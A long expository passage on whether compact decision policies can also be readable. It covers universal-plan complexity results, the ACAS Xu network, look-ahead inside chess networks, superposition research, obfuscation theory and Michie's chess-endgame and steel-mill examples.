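Each action has p preconditions, v of which introduce a new variable, and each variable can stand for b objects. If v is zero, E is 1 and variables don't reduce the estimate. With three preconditions, one new variable and ten possible objects, E is about 0.44. For 10 billion states, that lowers the estimate from roughly 300 million to about 6,000, ignoring constant factors.

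Both sides were partly right, because a plan chosen at random from all possible plans is almost certainly too big to store, but plans for real tasks are not random choices. Ginsberg also said that anyone who relies on a small universal plan has to show that the task allows one, and a result for a blocks task doesn't show that a traffic task does.

### The same count for the aircraft network

The counting argument for gates also applies to neural networks. The ACAS Xu network of 2016 had about 600,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they hold 19.2 million bits, so the network can represent at most 2 to the power 19.2 million policies. The real number is lower because different weights can give the same policy, as when two units in a hidden layer are swapped along with all their connections.

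The table the network imitates has 120 million states with five possible advisories each, so there are 5 to the power 120 million possible tables, or about 2 to the power 279 million. A network of this size can therefore reproduce only a tiny fraction of them exactly.

The network changes the best advisory in about 2% of states, but tolerating these errors does little to get around this limit. If each of the 120 million rows were filled in at random, with all five advisories equally likely, guessing would match 20% of them. The same counting method shows that for nearly all such tables, the best possible network with 600,000 weights would match only about 41%. The real network matches 98% because the real table is regular, and neighbouring states usually share an advisory.

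Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson write in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that "compactness means structure". They view a universal plan as a compact way of storing many plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal, and note that many of these plans share long stretches. Anything that allows a small encoding must contain repetition of some kind. A compact network has therefore found some regularity in the problem, but its size does not show whether a person could recognise or describe that regularity.

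### A limit that applies to structured problems too

Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström thought that neither side had settled the debate over universal plans with enough rigour. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, they defined what a useful universal plan has to do and asked whether a small one could do it. The plan must be sound, which means that it recommends only actions the agent can carry out and reports success exactly when the agent has reached the goal. It must be small and fast, with its size and the time for each decision growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem description. It must also be complete in a weak sense, so that an agent following it eventually reaches the goal from any state where that is possible. The route may be long, and the plan doesn't have to recognise states from which the goal can't be reached.

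They proved that no universal plan can meet all these conditions for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of classes of problems. The bottom rung holds problems that computers can solve reasonably quickly. On the next rung, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but apparently can't always find one quickly, and the rungs above seem harder still. If the hierarchy collapsed, every rung above the second would be no harder than the second. Most researchers believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

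The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. In the planning version, the agent sets each variable once and can then mark any clause that its choices satisfy. The goal is to have every clause marked. There are at most 8n³ possible clauses, and those not in the puzzle start out marked.

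Every puzzle with n variables has the same actions and the same goal, and only the starting state differs. A universal plan has to work from every starting state, so one plan would solve every puzzle of that size. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps, or about eight million for 100 variables, so a plan that chose each action quickly would also solve each puzzle quickly. A small, fast and complete plan would therefore be a short set of instructions for solving all puzzles of a given size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if such instructions exist for problems of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

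The difficulty is in choosing the values, not in the length of the solutions, which are fairly short. Better notation can't remove it, and Jonsson and Bäckström say explicitly that this includes Schoppers's variables. His plans for blocks don't contradict the theorem, because it only rules out a method that works for all problems, and getting blocks into a given arrangement is easy. Finding the shortest way to do it is hard, and Jonsson and Bäckström cite a result by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, no small and fast plan can always give the shortest sequence of moves.

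### What happens when one condition goes

A complete and fast plan is easy to construct if it can be large. The designer works out the right action for every state and puts the actions in a decision tree that tests one variable at a time. With 30 yes/no variables, each decision takes at most 30 tests, but the tree can have over a billion endpoints. The original ACAS Xu table also traded memory for speed.

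A plan can be very small if the agent is allowed to take a long time over each decision. The designer stores a planning program rather than precomputed actions. At each step, the program finds the shortest route from the current state to the goal and returns the first action on it. The program is the same size for every problem, although it may take exponentially long to run.

The plan has to be the shortest one, as Jonsson and Bäckström show with a small example. An agent has to switch on p, and it can also switch q on or off. If q is on, the program plans to switch q off and then switch on p. If q is off, the program plans to switch q on and then switch on p. Each plan reaches the goal, but the agent takes only the first action before planning again, so it switches q on and off forever.

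Small, fast and complete plans exist for problems in which a computer can find the shortest route quickly, and allowing random choices helps with some others. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström found a restricted class of problems that small, fast randomised plans can solve, under a definition of completeness that allows for chance. They also compared a randomised planner with an ordinary one on several sets of problems, and neither was consistently faster.

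A trained network gives up completeness. Because it is small and each decision takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, on a hard enough family of problems it must fail in some states that a slower method could handle. The theorem doesn't establish which states these are or how many, so the network could fail in one state out of a billion or in half of them. The theorem also concerns what happens as problems grow and doesn't apply to a single fixed problem, so the collisions that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks are not an example of it.

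### Chess without search

Like the tiny planning program, a network's weights might store a procedure for planning, or part of one, instead of a compressed list of answers. Chess is a good place to look for this because ordinary chess programs plan by searching through possible continuations, and researchers can remove the search and see what the program can still do.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games that people had played online, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. The network receives a position and a possible move and predicts Stockfish's estimate.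 To play, it evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest prediction, without examining the positions that might follow.

The largest network's 270 million weights take up about 1.1 GB at 32 bits each, while the training estimates alone would fill about 13 GB, even after the researchers rounded them. On the chess site Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required it to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network could not have memorised most of them.

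The researchers also ran a tournament between different engines. Its ratings are not directly comparable to those on Lichess.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
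| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

A network can play grandmaster-level chess without search, which is strong evidence against Ginsberg's expectation that approximate plans would be useful mainly for activities such as walking. His other point has held up better, since a fixed network can't use extra time to improve its play, and both AlphaZero and Leela play much better when they search. Search raises Leela's rating by 566 points, though some of that gain comes from a second network that scores positions during the search.

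The network was also 412 rating points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which corresponds to scoring about 9% of the points in a match between them. Its Lichess rating against other programs was 2299, much lower than its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of people and programs are hard to compare, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

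Two of the network's weaknesses come from treating chess as a lookup by position. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a repetition is coming. When several moves all win, it may also switch between winning methods from one move to the next, because it has no record of which one it started. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million weights had a checkmate in three moves but played towards one in five. This switching raises the risk of drawing or losing a game it should win. The researchers had to add separate checks for both problems.

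### Evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays well in new positions may have learned many rules of thumb, such as favoring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or it may work out what would happen after a move. Ruoss and colleagues found that, for the same total number of weights, networks with more layers solved more puzzles, up to a point. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%, compared with 55% for two layers and 41% for four. This would make sense if the network plans step by step from layer to layer, but it is weak evidence, because deeper networks may also be better at rules of thumb.

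Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights. Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about one square in one layer. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether Leela uses information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

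The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece, that made a different move best. They then copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. If its preference for the right move fell, the network had needed information in the numbers that were replaced. The researchers chose changes that hardly affected a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss them.

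In layer 10, changing the numbers for the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious connection to the solution or the alteration, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would have lowered it from 50% to only about 37%, on average.

This alone doesn't prove look-ahead, since a rule of thumb about checkmate patterns might also depend on the square where the checkmate happens. The researchers also traced how information moves between squares. One component of the network often passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first, which is the direction that planning would require. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers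 in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A small model trained to predict the best third move from Leela's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, which shows that the information is there, and the earlier tests show that Leela uses it.

The puzzles were not typical positions, though. In 83% of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because White sacrificed a piece and Black took it. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they couldn't explain why the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little.

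Cruz (2025) extended their result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, that it considers more than one line of play, and that how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Teams led by Bush and by Taufeeque have reported planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

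So describing a trained network as a compressed list of answers is incomplete, at least for chess. Leela's policy network learns to predict which moves a search program will examine most, so its designers were in effect compressing the results of a search. But in some positions, the network arrives at those results by doing something like a short search of its own.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

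Even if a network plans, confirming that the planning works may not be enough to show that the network will choose the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer had the right move and the final output didn't.

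They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar selection rules. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which Leela, once the correct first move had been played, gave each remaining correct move a probability above 50%. They then repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was working but something later in the network overrode it.

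Of the puzzles where the network overruled the right move, about 87% involved a sacrifice and 46% had a solution that ended in checkmate. In 68%, the network chose a quiet move instead. Leela also has a part that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles its estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues think the network has learned a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but occasionally wrong. When they adjusted its internal numbers to weaken this preference, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Removing the late layers would be a bad remedy because, although they spoil these puzzles, they improve the network's play elsewhere. Removing just the last layer lowers its rating from 2268 to 1670.

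### What each reading implies for a reviewer

If a network's weights hold compressed answers, reviewing it is much like reviewing the ACAS Xu table. The reviewer has to check many states, because good behaviour in one region is only limited evidence of good behaviour in another. A particular action may also have no reason behind it beyond its resemblance to actions in similar states.

If the network runs a planning procedure, a reviewer could examine the parts of that procedure. In the left turn, the reviewer could check whether the network predicts that the oncoming driver will yield, and compare that prediction with what the driver does. A fault in the prediction step could explain many bad decisions, and correcting it might fix them all. But the reviewer would still have to check how the network gets from the prediction to the action. The network could correctly predict that the other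 car will not slow down and still turn in front of it, if a later layer put more weight on keeping traffic moving.

The chess evidence points to a mixture of the two, and researchers understand only some of it. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 of 360 components of the same type that follow knight, bishop or rook moves, and one more that carries information back from a future move. Finding a procedure in part of a network doesn't make the whole policy legible. In the prediction test, a reader who assumed that Leela always plays the move its look-ahead finds would be wrong on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

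## The argument that compression makes a policy unreadable

Jenner and colleagues could inspect every number inside Leela, but they explained only part of how it chooses a move. One view is that this difficulty comes from making the encoding small, and its supporters can point to three effects. A network uses the same weights for many decisions. It may store several features in the same few units. And an encoding close to its minimum length has no room for names, repetition or separate modules. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

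### Shared weights

An engineer can correct one state in a policy table by changing its row and leaving the rest alone, but a network has no rows. Each of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks has 13,305 parameters, and every forward pass uses all of them.

Each decision depends on only some of the weights, because a unit at zero passes nothing on. A weight between two layers affects the result only if the units at both ends are above zero. If half of each layer is at zero in some state, about a quarter of the weights between those layers matter there, or roughly 3,000 per network. A different quarter matters in another state, so changing one weight may alter the calculation in about a quarter of all states, including ones the engineer did not have in mind.

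A policy with a single unit might multiply the car's speed by 2, subtract the distance to the obstacle ahead, and brake if the result is above zero. At 10 metres per second with an obstacle 25 metres away, the result is −5 and the car keeps going. A reviewer who thinks it should brake there could raise the weight from 2 to 2.6, which makes the result 1. But the car would then also brake in every other state in which it would reach the obstacle in 2 to 2.6 seconds, such as at 30 metres per second with an obstacle 70 metres away.

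Yet this policy is still easy to read. The weight is a time, two seconds, and the car brakes if it would reach the obstacle sooner than that. The same number applies in every state, so the rule is short enough to remember. Schoppers's plans for stacking blocks were small for the same reason, since one rule with a variable covered every block. Sharing a weight across states prevents people from editing the policy one state at a time, but they can still read it. Reading becomes harder when a shared number has several unrelated uses, for example if the same weight also helped the car recognise a red light.

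### Five features in two units

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that single units might do this back at least to Hinton's work in 1981. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration of superposition.

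They trained small networks to pack a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The network gives each feature an arrow, Wᵢ, in the space of stored numbers. To store the list, it multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored total and that feature's arrow, adds a constant b (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. In symbols:

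h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

With two stored numbers, only two features can have arrows at right angles, which keeps them from affecting each other. When the five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was present only 10% of the time, it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon was regular when the features were equally important and equally rare.

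Suppose every arrow has length 1. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72°, or about 0.31. Arrows that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart, and their dot product is about −0.81. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. The two neighbouring features still read 0.31 although they are absent, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

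Their formula shows why a network would tolerate it. If the features are equally important and appear one at a time at full strength, with no bias, the total squared error is

Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from features that the network fails to store. The second runs over all pairs of different features and is the loss from interference. Without ReLU, negative overlaps add to this loss too.

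| Arrangement of the arrows | Features stored | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Regular pentagon | 5 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Without ReLU, the network does best by keeping two features. With ReLU, the pentagon does slightly better than the opposite pairs, and both do much better than dropping three features.

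A negative bias can remove the remaining interference, but it also weakens or erases weak signals. To bring the neighbours down to zero and keep the feature itself at 1, the network would need a bias of about −0.45 and arrows about 1.2 long. A feature at half strength would then come out as 0.28, and anything weaker than 0.31 would come out as zero. The trained networks had only a slight negative bias.

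The scheme fails when several features appear together. Suppose the arrows stand, in order around the pentagon, for an approaching ambulance, a cyclist alongside, a closed lane, a wet road and a parked van. If the ambulance and the closed lane appear together, their arrows add up to one in exactly the cyclist's direction. The readout is then 0.62 for a cyclist who isn't there, and only 0.19 each for the ambulance and the closed lane. No other readout could tell this case from a cyclist at strength 0.62, because the two stored numbers are the same. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 2.3% of inputs.

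A person who looks at the first unit sees it respond to all five features and can't give it a name. The network represents each feature as a direction, and nothing in this network aligns those directions with individual units, so another training run could rotate the whole pentagon.

Compression harms rare features most. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature was no longer represented. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states the general rule that frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together adds less error. "Important" here means that the feature affects the training error. A feature that matters only in one dangerous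 state in a million has little effect on the average error, so designers who want the network to keep it distinct have to give it extra weight, much as Julian and colleagues penalised errors that changed the aircraft's advisory.

### Superposition in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in full-sized networks but were much less sure about the geometric patterns. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for it in language models, which store a direction for each of their tokens (words or pieces of words). These models have more than 50,000 tokens, but each direction consists of at most a few thousand numbers, so some must overlap.

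If a layer of m units has many more directions than units, the typical overlap between directions is at least about 1/√m. That is 0.14 in a layer of 50 units, like those of the small ACAS Xu networks, and 0.03 in a layer of 1,000. Liu and colleagues estimate that about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, which is 1,250 for the narrow layer and 500,000 for the wide one. A narrow layer therefore holds fewer features, and they interfere with one another more.

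If overlaps cause the errors, the part of a model's error that depends on its size should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the squared overlaps fell roughly as predicted, and the error fell as 1/m to the power 0.91. Doubling the width would remove about 47% of this part of the error, close to the predicted 50%. However, Liu and colleagues treated only tokens as features, and their theory leaves out the layers that process the text.

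Liu and colleagues could adjust the amount of superposition in their small experimental networks separately from the size. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. The researchers suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. Their result is probably the most direct evidence that a network can be smaller at the same level of performance if it mixes its features.

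Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they removed superposition from their small networks. They did this by penalising activity in the hidden layer, and the networks then made larger errors. They also pointed out that the trade-off may be about storage more than speed. A network with a separate unit for every feature would be much larger, but it could save time by running only the part needed for each input.

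None of these experiments tested a network that chooses actions. Superposition is useful when features are rare, and some of what a policy needs, such as the distance to the intruder, is present in every state. A policy network might still have rare features deeper inside, such as "the intruder is overtaking from directly behind", but separate experiments would be needed to measure how many it has and how tightly it packs them.

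### Mixed units without compression

Units that respond to several things are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of units in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that were most active for each of the two classes in a dataset of film reviews. More than 60% of these units were the same for both classes. Two random selections of 30% would have about 30% of their units in common, but some units may be very active for any text.

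A network can also have mixed units when it has plenty of room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises 2024 results by Lecomte and colleagues, who studied layers wide enough to give every feature its own unit. The random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same unit, and common training methods then kept them there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, may push a network to spread one feature over several units. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on networks with memory, mixed units appeared without any incentive because there are far more mixed arrangements than pure ones.

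In these cases, mixing doesn't save any space. To show that a layer compresses its features, researchers have to recover more features from it than it has units, which is a much harder test than finding a unit with two meanings.

### Computing with shared units

A policy must store features and also compute an action from them, and computation is harder to compress than storage. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that the number of features a layer can store is exponentially larger than the number of computations a network of the same size can do.

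Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 units can handle only 20 features if no unit is shared between features. When the features were always present, each unit handled one feature. When each feature was present one time in a thousand, every unit handled many features, and the network still computed useful approximations.

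Later experiments show that it is easy to mistake other effects for this kind of sharing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a small network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that noise in the design had mixed the inputs into the answers the network was trained to give. When they removed this mixing, the network's apparent advantage disappeared.

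*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) tried again with a measure that raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it. Suppose a network can either get 50 functions right and have an error of 1 on each of the other 50, or have an error of 0.7 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 and 49, so the two options are nearly equal. The fourth powers add up to 50 and 24, which strongly favours spreading the errors and sharing the units. The retrained network probably does compute in superposition.

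The researchers also worked out how the network does this. Each function has its own pattern of a few units, like a short code word, and the network decodes the patterns by a standard mathematical method. A reader who has the list of patterns can follow the network, so superposition doesn't make it permanently unreadable. Feature dictionaries are an attempt to produce such lists for much larger networks.

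### Names, repetition and modules

Redundancy is anything in an encoding that a decoder could restore if it were missing. The shortest possible encoding has none, so it looks random. If 90% of the bits in a compressed file were zeros, for example, another program could shrink the file to about 47% of its size. The same reasoning applies to any other pattern that a program could detect.

Readers depend on some of this redundancy. In the rule "if pedestrian_on_crossing then brake", the name takes up 22 characters, or 176 bits. Five bits are enough to identify one of 30 variables, and "if x7 then a3" brakes the car just as well. Merging similar parts also destroys information. A driving program might require a gap of six seconds both for turning left and for changing lanes. A compressor would store the number once, and a reader couldn't tell whether the two limits are equal for a reason or by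 coincidence.

However, names take up little space. Thirty names of 22 characters need 660 bytes, compared with about 17 kilobytes for the small network with 30 inputs described earlier. An engineer has to drop the names only to reach the minimum possible size, and a policy can be far smaller than its table while staying well above that minimum.

### Replacing a program with its smallest equivalent

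Cryptographers have a precise version of the claim that extreme compression destroys a program's structure. They study obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but people can't work out how. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proposed a modest version of this goal. If two Boolean circuits have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell from the rewritten circuit which one it came from.

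If computing time doesn't matter, an obfuscator can meet this goal simply by listing every circuit with the same size and function as the original and returning the first in alphabetical order. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, instead return the smallest equivalent circuit, breaking ties alphabetically.

Suppose one team builds a circuit for the left turn out of separate modules for pedestrians, signals and oncoming cars, and another team arrives at a tangle of gates by trial and error. If the two circuits choose the same action in every state, the procedure turns both into the same smallest circuit, because the result depends only on what the policy does. Any trace of the modules in that circuit would also appear if the procedure had started from the tangle.

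This proves that the history of the design disappears, but the smallest circuit may still be easy to read. Goldwasser and Rothblum observe that for some functions, a small equivalent circuit is "a great deal of information to give away". Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Barak and colleagues proved that anyone can reconstruct the source code of certain programs from any efficient program with the same behaviour. They admit that their examples are somewhat contrived.

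Goldwasser and Rothblum also describe a format in which the smallest version is especially easy to read. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the input bits in a fixed order. Each function has exactly one smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly from any reasonably small diagram of the same function. For a lock that opens for one code, the smallest diagram is a chain of tests, and following it to "open" gives the code. Minimising helps the reader here because it removes extra branches that might have hidden the code. But Ginsberg's counting argument also applies to diagrams, so most possible policies have no small one.

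Finding the smallest circuit is usually infeasible. For ten sensors, one control and 20 gates, Ginsberg's formula gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10⁸⁴ circuits. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that a much faster method would exist if P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most researchers doubt that P = NP. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce the smallest circuit.

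### Opacity without compression

Trained networks are far from minimal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that smaller networks inside a trained network can approximate its behaviour well. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes a way to remove units by replacing them with constants or combinations of other units, then folding their effect into the remaining weights. The units in a layer of 50 can also be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing the policy, whereas an ideal code would have only one version.

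Networks contain redundancy, but spare units and arbitrary orderings don't help a reader the way names and modules do. Training usually rewards correct outputs but not a layout that people can follow. This explains why networks are hard to read even when nobody has tried to make them small, and it applies equally to a network with 4,355 weights and a model with 70 billion. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear in large enough networks, and Liu and colleagues still found it in the largest models they tested.

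People can also make a program harder to read by making it longer. In the 1970s, Diffie and Hellman suggested adding unnecessary variables and statements to confuse readers. *A Qualitative Study of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2014) tested an early practical proposal for obfuscating any circuit and found that its memory use grew too fast for all but the smallest circuits. Barak and colleagues remark that, as any programmer knows, "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Their example of ordinary obfuscation is a prize-winning Morse code translator of fewer than 20 lines, which is very hard to follow even though the task is simple.

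### When smaller is clearer

Some researchers expect compression to make networks easier to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that lossy compression can remove redundancy and isolate a network's main mechanisms. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* scores units to decide which to replace, and the same score can guide both shrinking a network and proposing a simpler explanation of it. A network shrunk to save memory has to give the right outputs, but an explanation also has to respond correctly when researchers alter the network's internal values.

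Much of this argument depends on how size is measured. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses a code that assigns longer descriptions to parts that are harder to interpret, so a shorter description is easier to understand, provided that the code reflects what people find difficult. A policy stored in fewer kilobytes isn't necessarily easier to understand. The paper also describes the existence of a simple explanation as a hope, and if there isn't one, the search for a shorter description will fail.

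Pollock's four-word plan for the blocks, the two-second braking rule and Blockhead's short routine show that a policy can be both compact and clear when the problem has a regularity that people can name.

### How much of the argument holds

Only the claim that compression erases a policy's design has been proved. Replacing a policy with the smallest one that behaves identically removes everything that the behaviour doesn't determine. But trained networks are not the smallest policies with their behaviour, and the proof doesn't rule out that the smallest policy is readable.

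Weight sharing is part of how networks work, and it makes isolated edits difficult. Superposition is an empirical finding, which researchers have demonstrated in small networks and found strong signs of in how language models store tokens. The evidence for computing in superposition is newer and comes mostly from networks built for the purpose.

Smaller policies tend to be harder to read, but not always. The claim is most plausible when a network of a fixed design has to do the same job with fewer units, because more of its units then have to serve several purposes. It is weakest when the designer also changes the format, for example by replacing the network with a few rules. The superposition experiments measured reconstruction errors and overlaps between directions. They did not test whether a person could predict a policy's action or find a planted fault.

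## The view that a policy can be both small and readable

Donald Michie, one of the first British researchers in artificial intelligence, wanted policies to fall inside the "human window", where people can both understand them and carry them out. He looked for such policies in chess endgames, positions with only a few pieces left, because a computer could work out perfect play and chess masters could comment on the result.

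### A table and a rulebook

In chess, a player with a king and queen can force a win against a king and rook from almost every position. The largest encoding of perfect play is a table that lists the best move for each of about four million positions. Van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that it could be printed like a telephone directory. At 400 positions to a page, it would have 10,000 pages. Anyone could look up a position and play the listed move, but the entry wouldn't show why the move is best or how it helps to win.

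The smallest encoding is a program that contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. To choose a move, it follows every line of play to the end of the game. A person can easily check that the program is correct but can't carry out its search. If each side had 20 legal moves at every turn, looking ahead five moves by each side would mean following about 10 trillion lines.

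So a person can carry out the table without understanding it, but may be unable to carry out the rules even after understanding them. Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program in between. One sorts positions by recognisable features and pairs each group with a move. The other pairs each group with an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searches only as far as that goal. Splitting the search this way saves a lot of work. If each side has 20 moves available at each turn, five separate searches of one move each way cover 2,000 lines, while one search of five moves each way covers about 10 trillion.

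Van Emden and Vellino place both of these programs inside the human window by reasoning about the programs, and they report no test with human players.

They also argue that the programs in between are the cheapest to run, because a little extra memory saves a slow program a lot of time, and a little extra computation saves a huge table a lot of memory. If this were true in general, cutting costs would push designers towards the window. They admit that the argument needs an idealised market, because any computer on sale can hold the whole table for this ending. The argument also has a gap, since a program can balance memory against time without using any idea that a person would recognise, as the ACAS Xu network does.

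### The masters at Toronto

In 1977, at a computing conference in Toronto, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented the four-million-entry table for this ending. He had built it by working backwards, much as Bak and Tran later searched backwards from collisions. Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against it. The program defended with the rook and always chose the move that delayed defeat longest.

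The masters faced only winning positions but could not win, even after many attempts. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program repeatedly separated them and survived. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but the only explanation available from Thompson or the program was that each move was in the table.

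Michie concluded that the program lacked a "conceptual interface", a way to share its knowledge in terms such as goals, risks and themes. He expected cheap memory to tempt people into building similar tables for other subjects. Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who asks why a reading identifies a certain compound and is told only that a trillion-bit dictionary lists it that way.

The demonstration is good evidence that a policy can be complete and correct without improving experts' understanding. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have described the table's defence briefly, because the two masters who lost half-points at a conference were not studying the table for patterns.

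### The steel mill at IJmuiden

Michie's other main example came from industry. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated mill for rolling hot steel into thin strip. Each roller has to run faster than the one before it, and errors can cause very expensive stoppages. A computer controlled the speeds, while human operators watched and could override it.

The mill's productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls. At first the operators were tempted to intervene when the computer was controlling the mill more accurately than they could. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs and had become so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control posts empty.

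Michie took this as a warning about programs written only for performance. But the new mill also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators couldn't see what they were controlling. The consultants recommended, among other things, displays that would help operators understand the computer's decisions. Such displays might have solved the problem without any change to the control program, so the case is stronger evidence that operators need some explanation than that they need a readable policy.

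### Three programs for one endgame

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, compared three ways of recognising certain patterns in the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight: a program written by hand, a lookup table, and a decision tree learned by a computer from examples. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer.

The lookup table had only 428 rows because it listed combinations of features instead of positions. Each feature is the answer to a fixed question, such as whether the rook attacks the knight, and all positions with the same answers share a row. A person could read 428 rows in about an hour. But choosing questions that produce so few combinations takes a lot of chess knowledge that isn't in the table.

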